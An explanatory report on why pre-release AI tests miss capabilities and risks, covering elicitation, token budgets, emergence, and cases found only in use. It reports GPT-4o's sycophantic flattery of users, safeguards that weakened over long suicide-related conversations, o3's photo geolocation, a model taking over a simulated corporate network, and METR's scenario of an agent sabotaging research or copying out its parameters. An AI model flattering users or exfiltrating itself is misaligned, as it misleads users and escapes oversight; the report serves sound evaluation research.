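# Evaluating AI for strategic and high-stakes uses when some capabilities and risks appear only in use

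## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system for a high-stakes use?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and what harm it may cause. Companies that build general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, evaluate it before release, and both companies and governments base their release decisions partly on the results. Evaluation for a high-stakes use is narrower, because a hospital, a grid operator or a military staff wants to know how a particular system will perform on the organization's own cases, with its own people reading the output. The organization usually has to decide whether to use the system before anyone has seen it work under those conditions.

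Researchers noticed early that tests leave part of this question open. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) explained that developers at the time could forecast a large model's overall error on data like its training data, because that error falls in a regular way as models, datasets and computing power grow. They could not forecast which specific tasks the model would master or what it would produce for a given input, so they had trouble anticipating the consequences of a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

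### Model, system, capability, propensity and risk

A model is a trained program, a very large set of numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. People usually use a model as part of a system. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. For high-stakes uses, it works better to define a system somewhat more widely, as a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and users. This definition includes users because their skill and habits change the result. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. An agent is a system that takes many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, with little human input.

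Two organisations can run the same model and have different systems. If one of them gives the model access to patient records or to a control network, a test of the model alone covers only part of that organisation's system.

A system's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get it to do it, and its propensity is what it tends to do without being pushed. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but does not do so unprompted. Testing its ability to write such code would reveal nothing about its tendency to do so, or vice versa. To measure a dangerous capability, testers want an upper bound, so they push the system as hard as they can with better prompts, added tools, further training or more computation, which is known as elicitation. To measure a propensity, they put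 the model in situations where it has several options and record which one it takes.

In practice, capability and propensity each affect measurements of the other. Grey and Segerie point out that truthfulness depends on both knowing the facts (a capability) and tending to report them honestly (a propensity), so a new model may score higher on truthfulness only because it knows more.

When a model passes a capability test, this proves that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that it couldn't do so with the testers' prompts, tools and budget. Bengio and colleagues mention the case of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Anyone who had tested only with a plain prompt would have underestimated what the models could do.

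In safety engineering, risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and both depend on the setting. Mature industries quantify it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the United States aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill at, say, cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that make harm likely or unlikely.

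Judging a model by its capabilities alone can lead an evaluator to overestimate or underestimate its risk. A model that can write code to break into industrial control equipment may pose very little risk on an isolated computer where two vetted engineers read everything it produces. A much weaker model, far below any capability threshold, may pose a serious risk if a tired doctor accepts its suggested doses without checking them. To estimate risk, an evaluator therefore has to know who will use the system, for what, and with what protections. A developer who sells a general-purpose product cannot know most of this in advance.

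### What makes a use high-stakes or strategic

A high-stakes use is one in which a single error can cause severe or irreversible harm. A strategic use is a high-stakes use in military, intelligence or diplomatic decisions, where an adversary reacts. Four properties make these uses hard to evaluate, and real cases have them to different degrees.

- **Severe harm.** When one error can kill, average accuracy is a poor guide. The evaluator needs to know about the worst cases, which are usually the rarest.
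- **Hard reversal.** A rollback, which means withdrawing a system or returning to an earlier version, restores the software. It does not restore the patient.
- **Few chances to learn from error.** Some decisions come up once in a decade, and others never receive a clear verdict on whether they were right.
- **An adversary who adapts.** In a strategic use the other side studies how its opponent decides and changes its behaviour, so a good record against yesterday's conduct may count for little tomorrow.

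The first example is a command staff whose AI system reads intelligence reports and ranks explanations for why a neighbouring state has moved troops towards the border. If it wrongly puts an attack at the top, the commander may mobilise, the neighbour may mobilise in response, and nobody can later establish what would have happened otherwise. An opponent who learns of the system can also plant reports for it to read. This case has all four properties, and the third is especially troublesome because even the historical record will not contain the right answer.

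A hospital might use an AI system to recommend doses of a blood-thinning drug. A wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed, so the first two properties hold in full for the individual patient. The third holds much less, because the hospital treats many similar patients and can often find out fairly soon how they fared. Before anyone relies on the system, staff can also run it in shadow mode, on real cases but with no effect on treatment.

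A power grid operator is somewhere between the two. Its system advises the control room on which lines to disconnect during a fault, and bad advice could turn a local fault into a regional blackout. Operators can rehearse in simulation, but severe faults are rare and seldom repeat exactly. Saboteurs might attack the grid, but on most days the operator deals with weather and worn equipment, which do not adapt to the software.

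The grid case also shows why an evaluator has to look beyond the system itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides a deployment's context into the environment and the use case, and recommends first deciding whether that context is high-stakes. Whether or not it is, the next step is to look for failures that could cascade through connected systems, including those that contain no AI. The playbook then recommends limiting what the system may access and do. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, it recommends refusing deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards. This amounts to a judgement that no realistic amount of evidence would be enough to justify deployment when the worst outcome is absolute.

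### The life of a model, and what each stage can reveal

A model passes through several stages before and after the public meets it, and the evidence changes at each.

During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, then refines the model for particular purposes. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between refinement and testing until the model meets the desired specification. Evidence from this stage is plentiful and easy to collect. It is mainly overall error rates and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. This evidence covers only the model, at a point when most of the system has not been built.

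Next the developer adds the interface, tools and filters. Pre-release evaluation covers any test run before people outside the company can use the system. It includes benchmarks, attempts to elicit dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, which is a structured search for failures by people or programs that act as adversaries. These tests can prove that a capability or weakness exists, and evaluators can use them to explore situations too dangerous to wait for in real life. The tests are limited because somebody has to think of each one, or at least of the general area to search.

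Companies then use many of their models internally, often before any release. Internal deployment yields the first evidence from real tasks, with real deadlines and messy files, and the company can in principle keep complete logs. But its employees are unusual users because they know the technology, mostly want it to succeed, and ask for a lot of programming help and presumably very little medical advice, such as what to do about chest pain. Outsiders see almost none of this evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

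Limited access comes next in a staged rollout, in which a developer releases a system to larger groups or with wider permissions at each step, ideally with a gate (a condition set in advance) before each one. Selected customers and outside testers bring tasks that the developer did not choose. A hospital that joins can compare the system's advice with its own doctors' decisions. The number of participants is still small, and because the developer picked them, they are unlikely to include many people who would misuse the system.

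General release opens the system to everyone else. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. At that scale, a fault that affected one session in a million would occur hundreds of times a week even if each person had only one session. Effects on third parties also appear after general release, as do slow changes in how people work once they rely on a tool. Post-deployment monitoring, which measures a system and its effects in real use, can capture some of this if someone sets it up. When a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, the release cannot be undone because nobody can recall the copies.

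Developers later retrain models on new data, connect them to new sources and allow them more computation per answer, and any of these changes can alter what the system does. Evidence from the earlier stages then comes from a previous version of the system. Some of it still applies, but evaluators have to reassess how much after each update.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Because testing has limits, some people claim that the full range of an AI system's capabilities and risks becomes known only through use. A weaker version of this claim is that use always reveals something that tests missed. Someone who holds the strong version will see early deployment, under whatever controls are available, as the only real evaluation. Under the weaker version, better tests are still very valuable, and monitoring catches what they miss.

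Official assessments come closer to the weak form. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, list three limits of current methods: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no set of tests can anticipate every future failure. Tests tend to overstate usefulness. One study found that an agent's code worked but needed considerable human effort before a real project could accept it. Tests may also understate danger by leaving a capability undiscovered. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that testing before deployment can identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical settings.

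The evidence behind these statements does not all support the same form of the claim. Bengio and colleagues report a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. That seems to go too far, because the researchers measured the errors, so a test designed to find them can do so. The study shows that the usual benchmarks were not designed to find them. In a second study, from a medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses over the course of more than 300,000 real interactions. This evidence from use supports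 the weak form of the claim. Supporting the strong form would also require showing that no feasible test could have produced the same finding.

Feedback loops are a better argument for the strong form. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* mentions loops between people and AI that amplify biases. If doctors gradually come to defer to a system, and the system later learns from records that its own advice has shaped, the resulting harm comes from the use. It cannot be measured before deployment because it does not exist yet, although a long trial or a simulation might give some warning.

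The strong form has a weakness of its own, which is that use does not reveal the full range either. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, observe that a developer could watch real use for an arbitrarily long time and still not see every way the system can fail. They propose to estimate something more modest. After *t* test sessions, let *R*ₜ be the probability that the next session contains a failure unlike any seen so far. Their procedure computes an upper bound on *R*ₜ that remains valid however often the developer looks at it. Testing can stop at the first moment *T* when the bound falls below a chosen tolerance ε, with the guarantee

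P(*R*_T < ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.05, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one further session in a hundred would bring a new kind of failure.

This counts against the strong form of the claim, since tests before release can bound the rate of failures they missed. The bound holds only if the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a way that the developer knows and can correct for. Realistic sessions usually come from stored user requests, so the test still depends on earlier use. The bound also treats all new failures alike, even though a failure rate of one in a hundred may be tolerable for misnamed files but not for wrong doses.

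The weak form of the claim is much easier to defend, perhaps too easy. Any large body of use will turn up something new, and a claim that a trivial surprise can confirm does not help anyone decide. The useful, narrower question for a hospital or a command staff is whether use reveals things that would have changed the decision to deploy, and whether it reveals them before the harm is done. Grey and Segerie stress the second point when they warn against learning the full extent of advanced capabilities from their effects on the world. Strategic uses make this harder, because Li and colleagues assume in their calculation that the pattern of use stays fixed after release, and an adversary has good reason to change it.

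## Why do tests before release miss some of what a model can do?

A developer tests a model before release with a finite list of tasks, the prompting methods available at the time, a limited budget and one configuration of the system. Users later try other tasks, better prompting methods, larger budgets and new configurations, any of which can reveal a capability that the tests missed.

### Presence and absence

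Passing a capability test shows that a model can do the task, but failing one doesn't show that it can't. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of a hundred tests designed to tempt a model into lying. A single lie would be strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers would show only how it behaved in those hundred situations.

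For many products, engineers can limit this problem because they know what the product is for. A lift, for example, carries a rated load between a fixed number of floors. But a general-purpose model accepts any text, and its developer trained it on vast amounts of data without choosing its skills one by one, so nobody has a list of skills to check. The Centre for Future Generations compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are.

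A product built for one narrow use can still have all the capabilities of the model it runs on. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for it. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic. Similarly, if a hospital builds a dosing assistant on a general model, the assistant may answer questions about drugs the hospital never tested it on, or write a convincing fraudulent email, unless another part of the system stops it.

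Evaluators therefore have to argue indirectly that a capability is absent, for example by showing that the model fails at an easier task that the dangerous one depends on. This argument is weak unless they tried hard to make the model succeed at the easier task.

### Elicitation improves after release

In spring 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and was already offering to outside users (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, then fed that reasoning back and asked for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. Nobody had retrained the model,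 so it already had this ability when OpenAI released it.

The phrase lowered accuracy on a test of common sense from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. It also did not bring out the best the model could do on MultiArith, where eight worked examples with written-out reasoning raised accuracy to 93 per cent. Scores without the phrase also depended heavily on how the model was asked for its final answer. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7 per cent with one wording of that request and 54.3 per cent with another. An evaluator who happened to use the worse wording would have reported accuracy far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

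Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. When an enhancement such as a new prompt or tool raises a model's score, the "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times as much training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the enhancement. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Some required fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of data, but this typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

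These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues drew on results from other papers rather than running experiments, and had limited confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many language benchmarks, so a gain of five on one test does not make a model equivalent to a much larger one in general.

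Evaluators now routinely let models reason at length and use tools, so the surprise of 2022 is unlikely to recur, but they may still be missing something comparable. The best recent evidence for this concerns how much computation a test allows.

### A score depends on the computation budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt has a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

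AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and was still making progress at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed the range with a limit below 30 million tokens. Testers who had stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could carry out the full attack. Real networks may be harder targets, because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

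In the same evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical plant. This failure is relevant to the grid operator, but AISI cautioned that it did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that a newer version of Mythos Preview later solved both ranges. The newer version may have been more capable, so the change does not isolate the effect of elicitation, but it does show that a negative result may hold only briefly.

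*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that larger token budgets helped newer models more than older ones. Models released since November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain costs more than the last. A single run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker can easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several repeats of each.

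Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI estimated that the most capable models had a time horizon on its cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. But a larger budget cannot reveal more capability if the tasks are too easy. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100 per cent on the longest tasks in this collection even with 2.5 million tokens. None of those tasks would take a person more than 12 hours. Such a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because the evaluators have no harder tasks to give it.

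To find out whether the effect extends beyond cyberattack, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models large budgets on five other benchmarks. If run *i* earned its final score *s*ᵢ after κᵢ tokens, the average score at a budget of *t* tokens over *N* runs was

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · 1[κᵢ ≤ *t*],

where the last factor is 1 if the run had earned its score by then and 0 otherwise. A run keeps its credit once it has earned it, so the curve can rise or stay level but cannot fall. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is a lower bound on capability. If it has levelled off, extra tokens no longer help under that set-up, though different tools or prompts still might.

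| Benchmark | Field | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
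| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already give models large budgets on them. The HealthBench result is more surprising, since a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. If that is right, tests with a fixed budget will understate a model's skill at cyberattacks much more than its skill at medical advice.

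Test results also depend on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and gave it credit if any of them was right. This is a fair measure of an attacker's chances, because the target reveals which attempt worked. But nobody tells a doctor which of several answers to trust, so the score can overstate what a hospital would get from the model, even when it is a lower bound on what the model can do. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then abandoned it.

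### The system changes after the test

Even a test that drew out everything a model could do would cover only the system as it stood that day. Developers and customers then add tools and fine-tune the model for their own purposes, and the original developer cannot test combinations that other people have not yet put together. Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected a language model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. They also point out that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01 per cent of the original training, so many more people can extend a model's abilities than could have built it.

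Memory and cooperation among agents can also have large effects. Some programs let copies of a model hand each other sub-tasks, keep notes and learn from their mistakes. On one programming benchmark, such a program improved performance as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation would, but used about 80 times as much computation per answer. A test in which one copy answers one question would miss this gain. Agents that belong to different organisations are even harder to assess before release, because no single developer has access to all of them.

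A change of permissions that looks minor can create risks that earlier results don't cover. Suppose the grid operator's system has advised the control room for a year, and the operator now allows it to disconnect lines itself. The model is the same, but an error that an engineer would have caught can now black out a district. Results from the advisory period are still useful evidence of the quality of its advice, but they come from a time when errors took effect more slowly and an engineer could catch them.

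*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers models whose parameters keep changing as people use them. The parameters of today's leading models stay fixed between versions, and a model that appears to remember a user is looking up stored text, which the operator can delete. If a coding assistant learned continually from user satisfaction, it would gradually come to refuse less often as users objected to its refusals. Many of those users would be honest security professionals, so this could happen without anyone attacking the system. The results of refusal tests run before release would then be out of date. Constant retesting would only partly solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests.

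The essay offers arguments but no measurements, and its author thinks continual learning in leading models is still some way off. For now, most changes that make a test out of date are deliberate, such as a new version, a new tool or a wider permission, and whoever decides to make the change could also order a new test.

### Can developers predict new skills from smaller models?

Developers would know what to test for if they could forecast which skills a larger model would have. Researchers have disputed since 2022 how far such forecasts are possible. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* contrasted the smooth fall in a model's overall error with sudden jumps on particular tasks. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent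 at 175 billion. Overall error can fall smoothly despite such a jump because addition is only a tiny part of what a language model learns. It is therefore easier to forecast than a particular skill, just as seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a given day.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One case shows how easily experts can misread a failure. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame, but Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later did clearly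 better than chance. Wei and colleagues also found that elicitation methods can be emergent. In their data, step-by-step prompting overtook ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who had tried it on a small model would probably have given up on it.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a model must write a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its expected score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, so even improvement in the skill looks like a sudden jump.

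Wei and colleagues had already found, on six tasks, that a finer measure of error improved while accuracy stayed near chance. But they argued that partial credit cannot explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to credit, and that the finer measure did not let them predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

Later work supports a position between the two. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks with the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and the truth. Performance still improved only after the model's overall error in training had fallen below a threshold. Developers can forecast overall error, so knowing the threshold would help them predict when a skill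 will appear, but they cannot determine it for a skill that no model has yet shown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps.

Chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models of various sizes trained on addition. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, yet at many sizes they split into a group that did well on longer sums and a group that did badly. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see performance rise smoothly or jump suddenly as size increased, depending on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains during training to the point when a model learns which earlier words to attend to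 for a task. These models had at most 410 million parameters, and the chance of acquiring a skill rises with size, so it is unclear how much luck matters in the largest models.

Forecasts of how well a model will do on individual tasks remain unreliable in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that, under current methods, performance on a given task more often than not follows no predictable law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that forecasting is difficult even with carefully chosen metrics, and that models get worse at some tasks as they grow. In controlled settings, accuracy often follows a simple curve. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main run makes models with similar computation differ widely, and nearly every commercial model goes through such training.

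Schaeffer and colleagues identified a real effect but overstated its reach. Their argument is also less reassuring than it seems for high-stakes uses. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing measure but grows smoothly under a finer one. For a hospital, the all-or-nothing measure is often the right one because a single wrong digit makes the whole dose wrong.

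Developers can still find a skill before release even if they could not predict it. The dispute is about forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller ones, and once the large model is trained, its developer can test it on arithmetic directly. Unpredictability does make it harder to choose the tests and riskier to rely on results from smaller models.

### How much of the strong claim survives?

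Much of the evidence above counts against the strong claim that only use reveals the full range of a system's capabilities and risks. In two cases, a better test brought out the capability. Outsiders discovered the value of "Let's think step by step" after release, but OpenAI's own staff could have tried the phrase beforehand. AISI learned from simulations that a model could take over a corporate network, without waiting for a real attack.

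*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, argues that the danger can begin before any outsider uses a model. Thieves could steal its parameters, and withdrawing the public version would not help once they had a copy. Employees could misuse it in secret. An agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy its own parameters out of the company while staff were using it, or even during training. Tests just before public release come too late for all of these, so METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast capabilities earlier, and to secure and monitor models throughout. It still considers the later tests probably necessary. METR was reasoning about what powerful models might do and cited no incidents, but its argument about theft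 does not depend on assumptions about a model's goals.

A defender of the strong claim could answer that internal use is also use. That would keep the claim technically true but undermine its practical conclusion. If a model can cause serious harm in its first hours of work inside the company, early deployment is a poor way to find out whether it is dangerous.

A test result from before release may no longer hold if the methods, budget or configuration that the evaluators used change. The developer can partly account for this by reporting scores across a range of budgets and repeating the tests when tools or permissions change. Davidson and colleagues also propose a safety buffer, under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that evaluators consider hazardous. The right size for the buffer is uncertain because nobody knows how much capability future enhancements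 will add or how well they will combine. The buffer should be larger for a model whose parameters anyone can download, since people will be able to apply later discoveries to copies that the developer can no longer restrict.

Tests will still miss some capabilities because nobody thought of the input that would bring them out. The Centre for Future Generations quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a developer must deploy a model to a million people to discover some of the things it can do. This is a developer's impression, and the word "some" makes it a version of the weak claim. Large numbers of users search more widely than any test team, but their searching helps the command staff less, because an opponent who finds an input that misleads the staff's system has good reason to keep it secret until a crisis.

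## What has been discovered only once systems were in use?

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to show what people discovered only after release that earlier tests had missed. Each discovery was a capability, a propensity, a misuse (someone using the system to do harm), an effect on users (a change in what people believe, feel or do), or a mixture of these.

After any failure, it is easy to describe a test that would have caught it. An earlier test therefore counts as feasible only if the method already existed, someone had raised the concern, and the developer could have afforded the test.

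### Photographs that gave away their location

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering and can crop or enlarge parts of an image while reasoning. OpenAI (2025) described its tests in a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety. Outside red teamers had probed how the models handled images. Automated tests had checked whether the models refused to identify people in photographs, and o3 scored 95 per cent on the adversarial version. The card reports no test of whether the models could work out where a photograph was taken.

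Within a day of o3's release, users were asking it to guess where photos were taken. BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) reported on 17 April that the trend was already going viral. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, gave o3 a photo from a bar near his home in El Granada, California, showing a bit of road, a house and some hills. After almost seven minutes of cropping and comparing, the model guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, and named the El Granada area as its second choice. Willison later realised that ChatGPT had given the model his rough location. But o3 also gave convincing answers for photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires after he had removed the location data that cameras store with an image. Other users tried to get better guesses by changing the prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing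 AI's GeoGuessr Genius* includes a long prompt whose author thought it improved the guesses significantly.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the ability more carefully. It used 500 photographs taken in California, many of them staged to look like private snapshots, to compare 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of the task. The people placed 6 per cent of the photographs within 564 metres of the correct location, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define "precise geolocation". o3 placed 15 per cent within that radius, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same week as o3 but which does not reason at length, placed 14 per cent.

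Part of the ability existed before o3. Luo and colleagues also tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which gave a usable address for only 13 per cent of the photographs, although half of those addresses were within 400 metres. When they told it to work through the visual clues first, it gave an address for 74 per cent of the photographs it had previously failed to answer, and was within 564 metres on 12 per cent of them. Testers who only asked "Where is it?" would have mistaken the model's failure to answer for a lack of ability.

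OpenAI had tested for this capability two years earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reported that GPT-4V, an earlier model that could read images, could generally name the city at most, and warned that the ability could expose people who wanted to keep their location private. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024) then provided a benchmark of how precisely GPT-4V revealed locations in conversation. What was discovered in use was therefore a capability that could clearly have been tested for earlier. If OpenAI repeated its 2023 test on o3, it did not report the result.

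The discovery changed little. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media*, OpenAI said it trained its models to refuse requests for private information and acted against abuse, and it listed finding locations in emergencies as a benefit. A month later, according to Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's national security lead demonstrated the skill at a conference on geospatial intelligence. She said the company was still in the "very, very early stages" of finding out what the models could do. Researchers are still looking for a defence, and *GeoCloak* (2026) proposes editing the revealing details in a picture before its owner shares it.

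### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because of sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

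Before launching the update, OpenAI ran standard tests of mathematics, coding and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts also spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it released the update because users had reacted well.

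The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people often approve of flattery. A larger test would probably have given the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal when training the update, so the training and the test both favoured agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) adds that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

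Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but many people had already been exposed, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

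The problem found in use was a propensity, sycophancy, and OpenAI could have tested for it earlier. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the experts. OpenAI had some evidence of the problem before release but gave it too little weight.

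### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

By spring 2025 OpenAI was testing how its models answered questions about suicide, and o3 received perfect scores on avoiding unsafe replies to written requests about self-harm. OpenAI was also studying whether people came to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. After the sycophancy episode, it admitted that this research was not yet part of its launch reviews, and said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before.

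In August 2025, when GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for more than a year, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A model might direct someone to a crisis line when they first mentioned suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Much of the pressure to investigate this came from outside the company. That month the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that his long conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death, and journalists had reported on other users in crisis.

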